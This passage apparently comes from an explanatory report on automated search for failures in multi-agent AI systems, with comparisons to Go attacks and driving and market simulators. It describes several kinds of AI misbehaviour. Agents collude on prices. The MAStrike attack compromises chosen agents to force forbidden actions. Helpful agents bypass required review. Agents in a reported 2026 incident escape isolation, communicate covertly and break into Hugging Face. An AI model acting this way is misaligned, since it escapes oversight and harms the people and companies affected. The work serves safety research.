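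Another experiment asked agents to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that each contacted the queue 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the queue accepted 117. Thirty such programs could send that many requests in 44 minutes. Anthropic doesn't give the queue's capacity, so 117 jobs may be all it could have handled anyway.

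Anthropic also put three to eight agents in a Bertrand market, where sellers offer the same product and buyers choose the cheapest. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

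Anthropic describes the matching as collusion, but sellers can match prices without colluding. If the wholesale price is 10, sellers that all charge 10.01 are competing hard, and sellers that all charge 15 are not. Anthropic gives no price levels for the runs without communication. A better score for a search would be the average margin above cost, compared with the margin in a competitive market.

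### Copies of one model make the same choices

In an early version of a game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". They ran on the same model and started at the same time. In another experiment, agents could build anything impressive, and more than half chose either a ray tracer or a compiler that can compile itself. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but all do better if they all cooperate, the agents all defected at the same time.

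A mistake shared by many agents could do much more damage than a shared branch name. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 1 percent chance of making a particular bad decision. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least half make it together is about one in 10²². If the agents are perfect copies in the same situation, the chance is 1 percent. The average number of bad decisions is 0.3 in both cases, so we can't tell the two groups apart by testing single agents.

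This similarity makes part of the search easier, because a fault in one copy is a good clue to faults in the rest. But results from a group of copies may not apply to a mixed group. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models.

Groups can also fail at tasks that each member could do alone. In another test, which Anthropic ran 400 times per model, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, and the facts that favored the right one were divided among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

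People designed all these settings by hand rather than finding them with a search algorithm. The percentages measure how agents behave in situations that Anthropic chose, not how often groups of agents fail in ordinary use.

### Choosing which agents to compromise

*MASTRIKE* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates part of the search. Its method, MAStrike, tests groups arranged like a company, in which a main agent passes work to coordinators, which pass it to specialists. The searcher tries to make the group carry out a forbidden action, such as resetting a customer's password for a stranger. It is allowed to compromise two agents, but not the one that performs the action. This resembles an N-k search in a power grid, with compromised agents in place of failed lines.

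MAStrike first measures how much each agent contributes to an attack. It replaces the outputs of a set of agents C with coordinated misleading ones and records the share of attacks that succeed, v(C). It then calculates each agent's Shapley value, a measure from game theory:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\not\ni i}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr]$$

Here n is the number of agents, and φ is the average increase in the success rate from compromising agent i if the searcher were to compromise the agents one at a time in random order.

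A hypothetical bank has three agents that check password resets. One checks the customer's identity, one checks the device and one reviews recent activity.

| Compromised agents | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Identity | 10% |
| Device | 10% |
| Activity | 0% |
| Identity and device | 80% |
| Identity and activity | 20% |
| Device and activity | 10% |
| All three | 90% |

The bank would seem fairly safe if its agents were tested one at a time. The Shapley values are 45 percentage points for identity, 40 for device and 5 for activity. MAStrike also calculates each pair's interaction, which is how much more the two agents achieve together than the sum of their separate effects. For identity and device, the interaction is 80 − 10 − 10 = 60 points if the activity agent is honest, and also 60 if it isn't. The method adds each pair's Shapley values to its interaction and picks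 the pair with the highest total, which here is identity and device with 145.

In this example, the table already shows the best pair. The finance system that Xu and colleagues tested had six agents open to attack, and they tried all 64 possible sets, so they could also have picked the pair with the highest success rate. Shapley values are more useful in larger systems, where a searcher can test only a sample of the sets. Xu and colleagues found that a few agents accounted for most of the successful attacks and that these agents differed from task to task. Attacking two agents that each had a large effect sometimes worked little better than attacking one of them.

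After choosing the pair, MAStrike uses a language model to write the manipulations for both agents together, so that the agents' outputs agree. It runs the whole group, works out what blocked the attack, and revises the manipulations until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out. A judge evaluates each run, and an attack succeeds if the group carries out the forbidden action. For each model, the table compares MAStrike's results with those of the best of four rival methods.

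| Model that runs the group | MAStrike | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 19.4% |

Xu and colleagues developed the attacks against Claude and reused them on the other two models, so a search aimed directly at those models might do better. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from choosing the right agents, because three of the four rival methods also lacked repeated revisions.

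In one successful attack on the finance system, the agents that checked identity and the device were compromised. The uncompromised activity agent still flagged the request as risky, but the agent in charge of accounts reset the password because the other checks had passed. A designer could prevent this failure by letting any one warning block a reset, but the system would then refuse more genuine customers.

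Attacks succeeded much less often in customer relationship management, between 2.5 and 35 percent of the time depending on the model and the type of attack. These lower rates may reflect incompetence rather than safety, because the same groups often failed at legitimate work in this area, and the one that ran on GPT-5.5 completed none of its ordinary deal or communication tasks. A low attack success rate is stronger evidence of safety when the group also does its normal job well.

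### Searching for a variety of failures

*T-MAP* (2026) describes an evolutionary search designed to find many kinds of failure instead of small variations on one. The search tests a single tool-using agent, but the same design could work for groups.

The search keeps a grid that crosses eight kinds of harm, such as data leaks, with eight styles of attack, such as role-play. Each of the 64 cells holds the best test found so far for that combination. In each round, the search picks a random target cell and a cell with a successful test. A language model analyzes why the successful test worked and the target cell's test did not, then uses this analysis to write a new test for the target cell. The search also records which tool calls have worked one after another, so it can avoid sequences that usually end in an error.

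*T-MAP* reports results for agents with five kinds of tools, including email, a web browser and a file system. After 300 tests with each kind, the agent had fully carried out the harmful task in an average of 57.8 percent of cells. An evolutionary search without the analysis or the record of tool calls reached 32.5 percent, and one that revised each cell's test separately reached 15.6 percent. The full method also found an average of 21.8 distinct sequences of tool calls that caused harm, compared with 12.8 for the simpler evolutionary search.

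The 57.8 percent is the share of cells for which the search found at least one working test. It isn't the agent's failure rate, even under attack, because each cell received about five attempts and the search kept only the best. The figure also depends on scores from DeepSeek-V3.2, the same model that wrote and analyzed the tests. Its scores correlated at 0.83 with human scores on 96 runs sampled evenly across the levels of success. But the grid keeps the highest-scoring tests, so overrated runs are probably more common in the grid than in the sample.

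For a group of agents, the rows of the grid could be kinds of harm and the columns could be ways of arranging the group, such as giving the agents one shared channel or separate private ones. The search would then show a designer which arrangements allow which kinds of harm, instead of returning many versions of one failure.

### Auditing for collusion

Nakamura and colleagues looked for collusion with a planned set of experiments rather than a search. Their agents divided up tasks such as software jobs or hospital patients. Each combination of choices had a known total reward, so the program could calculate each agent's regret. The audit measures a "coalition advantage", the average regret of the other agents minus that of the suspected colluders. If two suspects could each have gained 1 more point and the other agents 4 more points each, the advantage is 3.

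In the main test, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel in addition to the public one, without hinting that they should collude. They compared runs with and without the private channel for 19 models. With the private channel, the judge's collusion score rose by an average of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 5, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The coalition advantage rose by an average of 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the test detected no effect on what the agents did.

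Nakamura and colleagues also report that the advantage rose for 11 of 19 models (58 percent), which is about what chance would produce. A longer test of one model, GPT-4.1-mini, found a significant rise, but they chose that model because it had shown a large effect in the main test, and they describe the result as exploratory. The better-supported conclusion is that a private channel makes agents' messages look more like collusion, and that a search relying only on a judge would overstate the problem.

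In other tests, some agents were told to pursue a hidden goal. In the hospital, colluding agents usually achieved their goal if they included the agent in charge of supplies, but a group of ordinary departments often failed because they controlled too little. This supports MAStrike's approach of choosing which agents to compromise by their effect on the whole group.

### Helpful agents that bypass review

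Choudhury and colleagues studied agents with no hidden goal. One agent needed a change to a file that another agent owned. The rules required the first agent to ask a reviewer, but the reviewer stopped responding after two practice tasks. The owner could make the change without review, though it had its own work to do and gained nothing by helping. The researchers called such unreviewed help a favor.

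Across four models, the owner did at least one favor in 58.8 percent of 400 series of tasks in small artificial code repositories. It did so in 95 percent of 80 series based on real repositories. Five of the ten scored tasks in each artificial series contained a trap, in which the obvious change would break an absent third team's software. On these tasks, 43.7 percent of favors harmed the absent team, although there was always a safe way to make the change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused almost no harm, while the other three models harmed the team in 25 to 75 percent of their favors on trap tasks, depending on the model and the practice tasks.

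These rates depend on the deliberate traps, and the agents could not see the damage because the visible tests still passed. The rates show that the failure is easy to produce, but they don't show that nearly half of such favors would do harm in a real company.

The researchers then changed the setting for one of the models, GPT-6-Luna. Each row of the table comes from 20 series.

| Change to the setting | Tasks with a favor |
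|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Agents may ask only the reviewer for changes | 61% |
| Owner gets 8 turns per task instead of 15 | 43% |
| No shared message channel | 20% |
| Owner gets 4 turns per task | 0% |
| Agents may edit only what their own task requires | 0% |

Telling agents to ask only the reviewer worked poorly because the owner could still read the requests in the shared channel and volunteered to help. A limit of four turns appears to solve the problem on its own, but when Choudhury and colleagues kept that limit and added a sentence telling owners to help where possible, favors reappeared in 87 percent of tasks. An engineer who tested only the turn limit would have missed this failure. A search over combinations of settings could find such interactions.

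### Failures without an attacker

None of these studies used an algorithm to search for failures among agents with ordinary instructions. MAStrike and T-MAP look for failures caused by an attacker. Anthropic's conflicts, the unreviewed favors and the tests with a neutral private channel involved only ordinary agents, but people chose the settings to test. Failures among ordinary agents can be serious. Choudhury and colleagues cite the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, which involved unauthorized coordination among OpenAI's agents.

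One reason for the emphasis on attackers is that an attack has a clear goal, so a program can check whether the forbidden action took place. With ordinary agents, someone must first decide what counts as harm, including harm to people whom no agent represents, like the absent team.

The search also needs limits on the instructions it may write. Without them, the easiest way to make agents sabotage one another is to include an instruction to do so, which makes the search an attack. An engineer could draw instructions from real user requests and let the search choose only how to combine them. In Anthropic's programming conflict, for example, the search could vary the number of agents, their permissions, how much their tasks conflict and whether they know about one another. The score could be the number of times an agent disabled another's access, counted from the computers' logs, so that sabotage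 would still count if the agents later reached a truce.

A search would also need to run each setting many times, because the same group can behave differently each time. With Mythos 5, for example, 2 percent of runs end without a truce. At that rate, there is a 55 percent chance that 30 runs would all end in a truce and the search would miss the failure.

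## How far the search scales as adaptive agents multiply

More runs would catch that failure, but every run uses the time of every agent in the group. Anthropic's conflict experiment put three agents together for up to four hours, 120 times per model, or up to 1,440 agent-hours for one setting. Testing every combination of ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the agents know about one another, would require 1,024 settings and up to about 1.5 million agent-hours, which is about two months with a thousand agents working at once.

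The searcher can reduce the agent-hours by testing fewer settings. If no failure needs more than two of the ten conditions, six well-chosen settings cover every combination of values for any two conditions, and the search takes 8,640 agent-hours. If failures can need three conditions, twelve settings are enough. The searcher can also keep all 1,024 settings and run each only five times, which takes about 61,000 agent-hours. Five runs have a 97 percent chance of showing a failure that happens half the time, but only a 10 percent chance of showing one that happens in 2 percent of runs.

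The number of agents is harder to reduce. One four-hour run with 1,200 agents uses 4,800 agent-hours, more than three times as much as all 120 conflict runs. Replacing a large group with a small one, as the equilibrium searches do, can hide failures that need many agents. Suppose one agent in 5,000 would find a way to contact other agents it is supposed to be isolated from. A group of three would include such an agent about once in 1,700 runs, but a group of 20,000 would include at least one 98 percent of the time.

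Anthropic had groups of agents build a fantasy game together for 12 hours. As the groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, a smaller share of the proposed code changes made it into the game, and the drop was steep for two older models. A test with ten agents would have made those models look better coordinated than they were at 80.

### Agents that change

A failure can also disappear or change form when the agents run on a different model. In the game experiment, 80 agents running on Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes but completed few of them, because the changes often conflicted. Agents running on the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, mainly by avoiding one another's files. An engineer who had spent months building tools to resolve conflicts would then have faced a different problem, agents that hardly worked together. Agents running on Sonnet 5 did better at both,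 sharing files and still completing their changes.

Fixing one problem can cause another. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels and threaten rivals in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed the behavior to this training combined with some business-specific training, and the behavior disappeared in Opus 4.8, which was trained without either.

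A group that uses models from three suppliers, each updated every two months, changes 18 times a year. Rerunning a saved list of old failures after each change takes fairly little compute, but it is less clear how much this proves. The best measurements of that come from the board game Go.

### Attack and repair in Go

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against a fixed copy of it. The attackers could query KataGo's neural network but not see its weights. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

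Wang and colleagues then blocked early passing and repeated the attack. This time the attacker got KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. The attacker was trained with less than 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. Although it lost to amateurs, its "cyclic" attack won more than 97 percent of games against a version of KataGo that searched enough to be superhuman.

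KataGo's developers began training it on such positions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that fix and two others. In one, an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it, for nine rounds. The other was a new program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won. "Visits" measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and the December 2023 version plays at a superhuman level with about 64.

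| Program | New attack | Visits | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
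| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs worked against the attacks they were built for. The original attacker never beat the December 2023 version, and the program produced by the nine rounds beat all the earlier attackers in the series. But small changes to the shape or size of the ring defeated that program again, although a human who understands one version of the attack can easily defend against the others. Training the separate attacker took less than 5 percent of the compute used to train the defended program.

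Repairs also made attacks somewhat harder, mostly when the defended program had time to search extensively. The separate attacker's win rate fell from 81 to 4 percent when the defended program searched eight times as much. Against the December 2023 version, the cyclic attacker's win rate fell from 65 percent at 4,096 visits to 27 percent at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

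Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defenses. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, but nobody knows how large that collection would have to be.

A newer defense combines convolutional layers, which are good at local patterns, with transformer layers, which are better at patterns across the whole board. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* that it cut the original cyclic attacker's success rate from 70.44 to 23.91 percent, using 24 games from the earlier research. They did not train a new attacker against it. KataGo's own repair had cut the same attacker's success rate to zero and still failed against new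 attackers, so the lower rate is weak evidence that the newer defense is secure.

KataGo has since moved to a transformer design, according to AI Sensei, a service that uses it to analyze games. The win rates above don't apply to that version. The earlier vision transformer's losses are a reason to test KataGo again rather than assume the new design solved the problem.

The same cycle appears outside Go. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) let attacks and defenses adapt over eight generations on a simulated car and a simulated walking robot. By the fifth and sixth generations, the attackers were targeting the new defense, and some failures persisted to the end. Each system was run only once, so the order of events could easily differ in another run.

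Go is an easier case than a group of language models because it has two players, a fixed set of legal moves and a clear winner, and the target does not change while the attacker trains. If nine rounds could not remove one kind of failure in Go, a few rounds of testing are unlikely to remove one from a group whose members all adapt.

### No upper limit on the damage

The exact methods for power grids and bank networks can prove that no case in their models is worse than the one they found, because they have equations for how the rest of the system responds. Nobody has such equations for language models. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker gives only a lower bound on "exploitability", the game-theory term for the most that any opponent could gain. An attacker that wins 42 percent of games doesn't rule out a better one that wins 90 percent.

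A search that finds nothing can be misleading. During the nine rounds in Go, three attackers each did poorly against the version they had trained to beat, so those versions looked secure. The final attacker beat all three versions. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

Random testing can put a statistical limit on how often a failure happens, but it takes many runs. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 runs of ordinary use, a tester would need about 300,000 runs without that failure. At 12 agent-hours each, that is 3.6 million agent-hours, and the tester has to start over when a model changes. The limit also doesn't apply to an opponent who studies the group and looks for its weaknesses. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness, describes how attackers of machine-learning models repeatedly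 got around defenses built for earlier attacks.

Engineers can set a firmer limit on the worst case by restricting what the agents can do. For example, if no agent can access a payment system, no combination of behaviors can move money through it. As long as the restriction holds, engineers can rule out this failure without predicting what the agents will do.

### Similar agents and cheaper tests

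Some features of AI agents make the search easier. Copies of one model with the same access are interchangeable, like the traders in the equilibrium searches, so if each of thirty copies gets one of two instructions, there are 31 cases to check instead of about a billion. A searcher can also test a suspicious file or message on one copy before testing it on a whole group.

Anderson draws the opposite lesson from the same similarity. If something in a shared environment makes one copy misbehave, it may affect thousands at once. He recommends monitoring a group with models from a different family. This advice also makes sense for a model that searches for failures, because a copy of the agents under test may overlook whatever they overlook.

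Testing cheap models first can also save money, much as a surrogate saves runs of a slow simulator. Suppose a small model costs a twentieth as much to run as an expensive one. Screening all 1,024 settings with the small model and repeating the worst 50 with the expensive one costs about as much as 146,000 agent-hours of the expensive model, a tenth of the price of using it for every setting. Wang and colleagues used a similar approach in Go, training attackers first against earlier, weaker versions of KataGo with little or no search, then against stronger ones.

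Screening with weaker models works when they share a flaw with the stronger ones. In the conflict experiment, the oldest models reached far fewer truces than Mythos 5, so screening with them would have raised many false alarms. Missing a real failure is more dangerous, and this could happen because a weaker model might be unable to carry out the failure at all.

A search can also avoid the computation needed to train an attacker. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for a varied set of situations in which a group's trained policies fail. MADRID needs no training or gradients and treats the policies as black boxes, but it still has to simulate each situation with the full group.

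### Letting agents do the searching

Anthropic tested whether agents could search better as a group than alone. It gave 45 agents the same instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own computer, and all of them shared a forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, other agents worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code.

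With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found about 10 flaws per million tokens and the independent agents about 3, but the independent agents had been told to look in the core code, and roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Counting only flaws in the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods about equally efficient. The group's main advantage was that it could decide where to search. Its agents also built their own tools and specialized in different kinds of flaw.

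Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, and this overlap gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both methods missed. The group found 12 of the independent agents' 21 flaws, or 57 percent. If it also found 57 percent of all the flaws in the core code, its roughly 133 finds there imply a total of about 233, of which the two methods together missed about 90. The true number is probably higher, because flaws that are easy for one method to find tend to be easy for the other. People searching for failures in groups of agents could use the same calculation, and a small overlap would suggest that many failures remain to be found.

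The choice of model mattered a great deal, since a group running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws. The task also suited a group unusually well, because code doesn't change while agents read it, one agent's miss doesn't spoil another's work, and another agent can check each reported flaw. Searching for failures in a group of agents would require running that group many times. Better searchers would reduce the number of runs but not the resources each run takes.

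Reading the results also costs money. When METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, it spent about $400,000 in computing credits analyzing roughly 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and running related experiments. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

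### What a search before July 2026 would have needed

The attack on Hugging Face's systems began during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking skills. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a service they all used, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the break-in, and METR believes they did so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

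A searcher who listed whether the agents could communicate as a condition would have entered "no" and missed the failure. To find it, the search had to include the shared service in the system under test, even though nobody had intended that service as a way to communicate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points to several other conditions. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents most involved also used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning. OpenAI believes the agents' habit of contacting one another came from training for authorized teamwork, so a search using a model without that training might have found nothing.

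OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and system prompt it uses as safeguards in ChatGPT. If a failure happened in 10 percent of runs under test conditions and 0.1 percent with these safeguards, a searcher who made 120 runs with the safeguards would have an 89 percent chance of seeing no failure.

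Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the exchange, but the attack on Hugging Face started almost three days later. A search that used four-hour runs and scored only attacks on outside companies would have stopped too early to find it. Scoring unauthorized messages could have revealed the problem on the first evening.

OpenAI might have found the problem more easily without a search. One of its teams had noticed unauthorized messages and internet access in late May, during training. In early July the company rebuilt the shared service, which erased the messages, but the agents soon found another way to communicate. As in Go, the repair blocked one route but did not remove the tendency. OpenAI also says that its monitoring of the agents' reasoning, which it had not switched on for this test, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.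 METR did not check OpenAI's report.

The incident also shows that a worst-case search can cause the harm it is meant to find. Such a search combines difficult tasks, capable models and weak safeguards, then keeps the cases in which something goes wrong. Anderson mentions a second case, from security tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate between test runs.

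OpenAI has responded with stricter isolation and mandatory monitoring when it tests its more capable models with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These are sensible minimum conditions for a search too. But isolation can remove the failure, because a test without shared services can't show what agents would do with them. The searcher therefore needs sealed copies of those services, with fake accounts and fake outside companies, and a separate team to check that there is no route out of the test.

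### Evidence that would settle the question

The most direct test would be to plant known failures in groups of 3, 10, 30 and 100 agents and measure how much computing time the search takes to find them. Some failures should involve only two agents and others a dozen. If the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents, the search scales. If it doubles with every added agent, a search that takes an hour with 10 agents would take more than a century with 30. The test should also give a random search the same computing time, since much of the apparent success of clever search methods in driving disappeared when the comparison was fair.

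Repairs should make the next search harder. After each repair, a new team should start without the old attacks, use different models and get at least as much compute as before. The result would be convincing if several such teams found few failures, with most of them found by more than one team. KataGo did not meet this standard after nine rounds of repair, at least when it had little time to search for moves.

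The search should also predict failures in agents it has not yet tested. Engineers could publish a sealed list of expected failures before a new model arrives, then count how many occur and how many serious failures were not on the list. No such record exists yet for groups of agents. Groups are also rarely tested. In the reports that AI companies publish with their models, Anderson found only one multi-agent test, the business competition, apart from some basic tests for Claude Opus 5.

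Researchers could use the Hugging Face incident to test automated search now. They could give a team that has not studied the incident a sealed copy of the original setup and only the information OpenAI had at the start of May 2026. If the team's search found the unauthorized messages at an affordable cost, that would be better evidence that the search scales than any number of failures found in artificial tasks.

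## Judging whether a found failure is plausible

A search of that sealed copy might also find messages that agents could send only because the copy has a fault. Someone has to check for such faults after every successful search, and the check matters more as searches get stronger.

### Why a strong search finds the simulator's mistakes

Suppose a million random runs of a driving simulator include 1,000 genuine crashes, with safety margins between 0 and −5 metres. In another 100 runs, a programming error puts two cars in the same place and the simulator reports a margin of −10. A failure picked at random is genuine 91 percent of the time, but a search that minimizes the margin tends to keep the lowest values, and the 100 lowest all come from the programming error.

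Small inaccuracies cause trouble too. Suppose true margins have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the simulator adds a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. If both are normally distributed, a run with a simulated margin of m has an expected true margin of

$$\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,(m-\mu)$$

With μ = 10, σ = 3 and τ = 2, a run that crashes in the simulator with a margin of −1 metre has an expected true margin of 2.4 metres. About 92 percent of such runs would be safe in reality.

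Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, searched for failures in three lane-keeping programs using three simulators. When the search used one simulator, only 47 percent of the failures it found also occurred in the others. The share rose to 70 percent when the search ran each road in two simulators at once and favored failures that occurred in both.

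If a realism score is part of the search's reward, the search will exploit errors in the score, so a good score is not reliable evidence that a failure is plausible. Li and colleagues rewarded their search for avoiding driving they had defined as unnatural, so low penalties in its results are not independent evidence of realism. A tester should check realism with at least one measure that the search doesn't use.

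Whether a found failure is plausible depends on whether the scenario is physically possible, how likely it is, whether real participants would behave that way, and whether the failure still occurs in a better model. A scenario can look plausible by one of these criteria and implausible by another. For example, driving the wrong way on a motorway is physically possible and very unlikely, but real drivers do it.

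### Physical limits and better models

Physical limits are the easiest to check. A car that takes a curve of radius r at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r. At 20 m/s on a 20-metre radius, that is 20 m/s², about twice what ordinary tires can provide on a dry road, so a tester can reject the scenario without another simulation. But the limits can be wrong. A braking limit of 8 m/s², for example, would reject real emergency stops by cars with good tires.

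Rerunning a failure in a more detailed simulator can catch subtler errors. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin and colleagues distinguish spurious failures, which occur only in the simpler simulator, from missed failures, which occur only in the more detailed one. They consider missed failures the more serious problem, because spurious ones only waste effort.

A second simulator is a good check on a failure only if it models the cause of that failure more accurately than the first. If a crash depends on sun glare and only the first simulator includes glare, the crash's absence in the second is no reason to reject it. Even if the failure appears in both, it may come from a simplification they share.

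### How unusual the disturbance is

The raw likelihood of a run is hard to interpret. If a driver takes the most common action with probability 0.9 at each of 100 steps, even the most ordinary sequence has a probability of only 1 in 38,000. It is more useful to ask what share of ordinary events are at least as unusual as the one found. For two normally distributed disturbances, the share beyond Mahalanobis distance d is

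$$e^{-d^2/2}$$

The most likely crash of the two braking cars lies at distance 3.05, so about 1 percent of ordinary braking events are at least as unusual. For the crash at 8 m/s² and 1.5 seconds, the share is 1 in 22,000.

Cohort and colleagues propose another measure of plausibility, a score for clearing houses' stress scenarios. They recommend treating a good score as a reason not to reject a scenario, but not as a reason to accept it.

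### Whether the other participants behave realistically

One way to check simulated drivers is to compare how often they do something with how often recorded drivers do it. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which builds on the relative entropy D from the bank searches:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12D(P\|M)+\tfrac12D(Q\|M)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

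With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose recorded drivers brake hard in 1 percent of moments. A simulator in which drivers brake hard in 5 percent of moments gets a distance of 0.10. A simulator in which nobody brakes hard gets 0.07, so it looks more realistic even though it leaves out the behavior that matters most for safety. The paper therefore also compares the rates of collisions, road departures and traffic violations.

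The best-known benchmark is the one that Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, set up for simulated road users. A simulator sees about one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight. For each of nine measurements, such as speed or distance to the nearest object, the evaluator makes a histogram of the simulated values and looks up how common the recorded value is. If p is that share at moment t, the result for one measurement over T moments, and the overall score, are

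$$m=\exp\left(\frac1T\sum_t\ln p_t\right),\qquad \text{score}=\sum_j w_j m_j$$

If the recorded speed falls in a bin that holds 50 percent of the simulated speeds at one moment and in a bin that holds 12.5 percent at another, m is 0.25. Cars that continued at constant velocity scored 0.287 overall, the best entry in the paper scored 0.645, and an exact copy of the recordings scored 0.722. The copy doesn't score 1 because the histogram ignores when each value occurred.

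In the 2023 version of the score, collisions and road departures each counted twice as much as any other measurement. In the 2025 version, each had a weight of 0.25, according to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025). This makes the score sensitive to errors in the recordings. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) cites an analysis in which imaginary drivers identical to the recorded ones, except that they never collide or leave the road, would score 0.72. Drivers who also reproduced the recorded accidents would score 0.82. Many of those accidents are probably labelling errors, so a simulator can lose points for not reproducing them.

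The benchmark also scores a simulator across thousands of scenes rather than judging a single crash. Montali and colleagues warn that the recordings contain few rare events, and that designers who remove collisions from their simulators also remove the distracted drivers found on real roads. A high score is therefore weak evidence about a simulator's most dangerous behavior.

For a single crash, rerunning it with different simulated drivers in the other cars is more informative. Montali and colleagues point out that drivers replayed from recordings seem too aggressive because they never give way, while simple rule-based drivers are too accommodating. Drivers trained only against copies of themselves can develop habits that no human shares. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, reduced this problem by penalizing such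 drivers for departing from a model of 30 minutes of human driving. In tests against recorded traffic, the share of runs with a collision that was the trained driver's fault fell from 2.1 to 0.7 percent. A crash that occurs with replayed drivers, rule-based drivers and drivers trained to stay close to human behavior is more believable than one that occurs with only one type.

### Realism in order books

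For market simulators, Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues (2019), in *Get Real*, collected statistical patterns that appear in most real order books. Write r for the return, the change in the logarithm of the price over a short interval. Three of the patterns are:

- Large price moves are more common than in a normal distribution. A standard measure is kurtosis, E[(r − μ)⁴]/σ⁴, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for real returns.
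- Volatile periods cluster. The correlation between r² now and r² later stays positive for several days.
- Prices move more when buying and selling are less balanced. If P is the difference between the volumes bought and sold, divided by their total, the average price move is roughly αP^β.

Vyetrenko and colleagues tested two groups of simulated traders in ABIDES, the simulator Byrd later used to study spoofing. The simulated markets differed significantly from real ones, though the more varied group of traders produced a closer match.

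But traders who place orders at random can reproduce some of these patterns, including frequent large price moves, according to earlier work that Vyetrenko and colleagues review. These patterns may come from the exchange's rules, so a simulator can match them even if its traders behave nothing like real ones. Judging a failure that depends on how traders react to a spoofer therefore requires testing those reactions directly.

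### Where scores and people disagree

In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) had 50 people judge the safety and realism of simulated drives, mostly through virtual-reality headsets. The usual automatic test passes a car if it stays in its lane, so it passed a car that ran a red light and another that ignored a speed bump and headed for solid posts at 50 km/h. The simulated speed bumps were unrealistic because their sharp edges damaged the car even at reasonable speeds.

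Human ratings are not a fixed standard either. Birchler and colleagues found that safety ratings depended on how complex the scene was and whether participants could control the car's speed, and that realism ratings varied with the participant's age.

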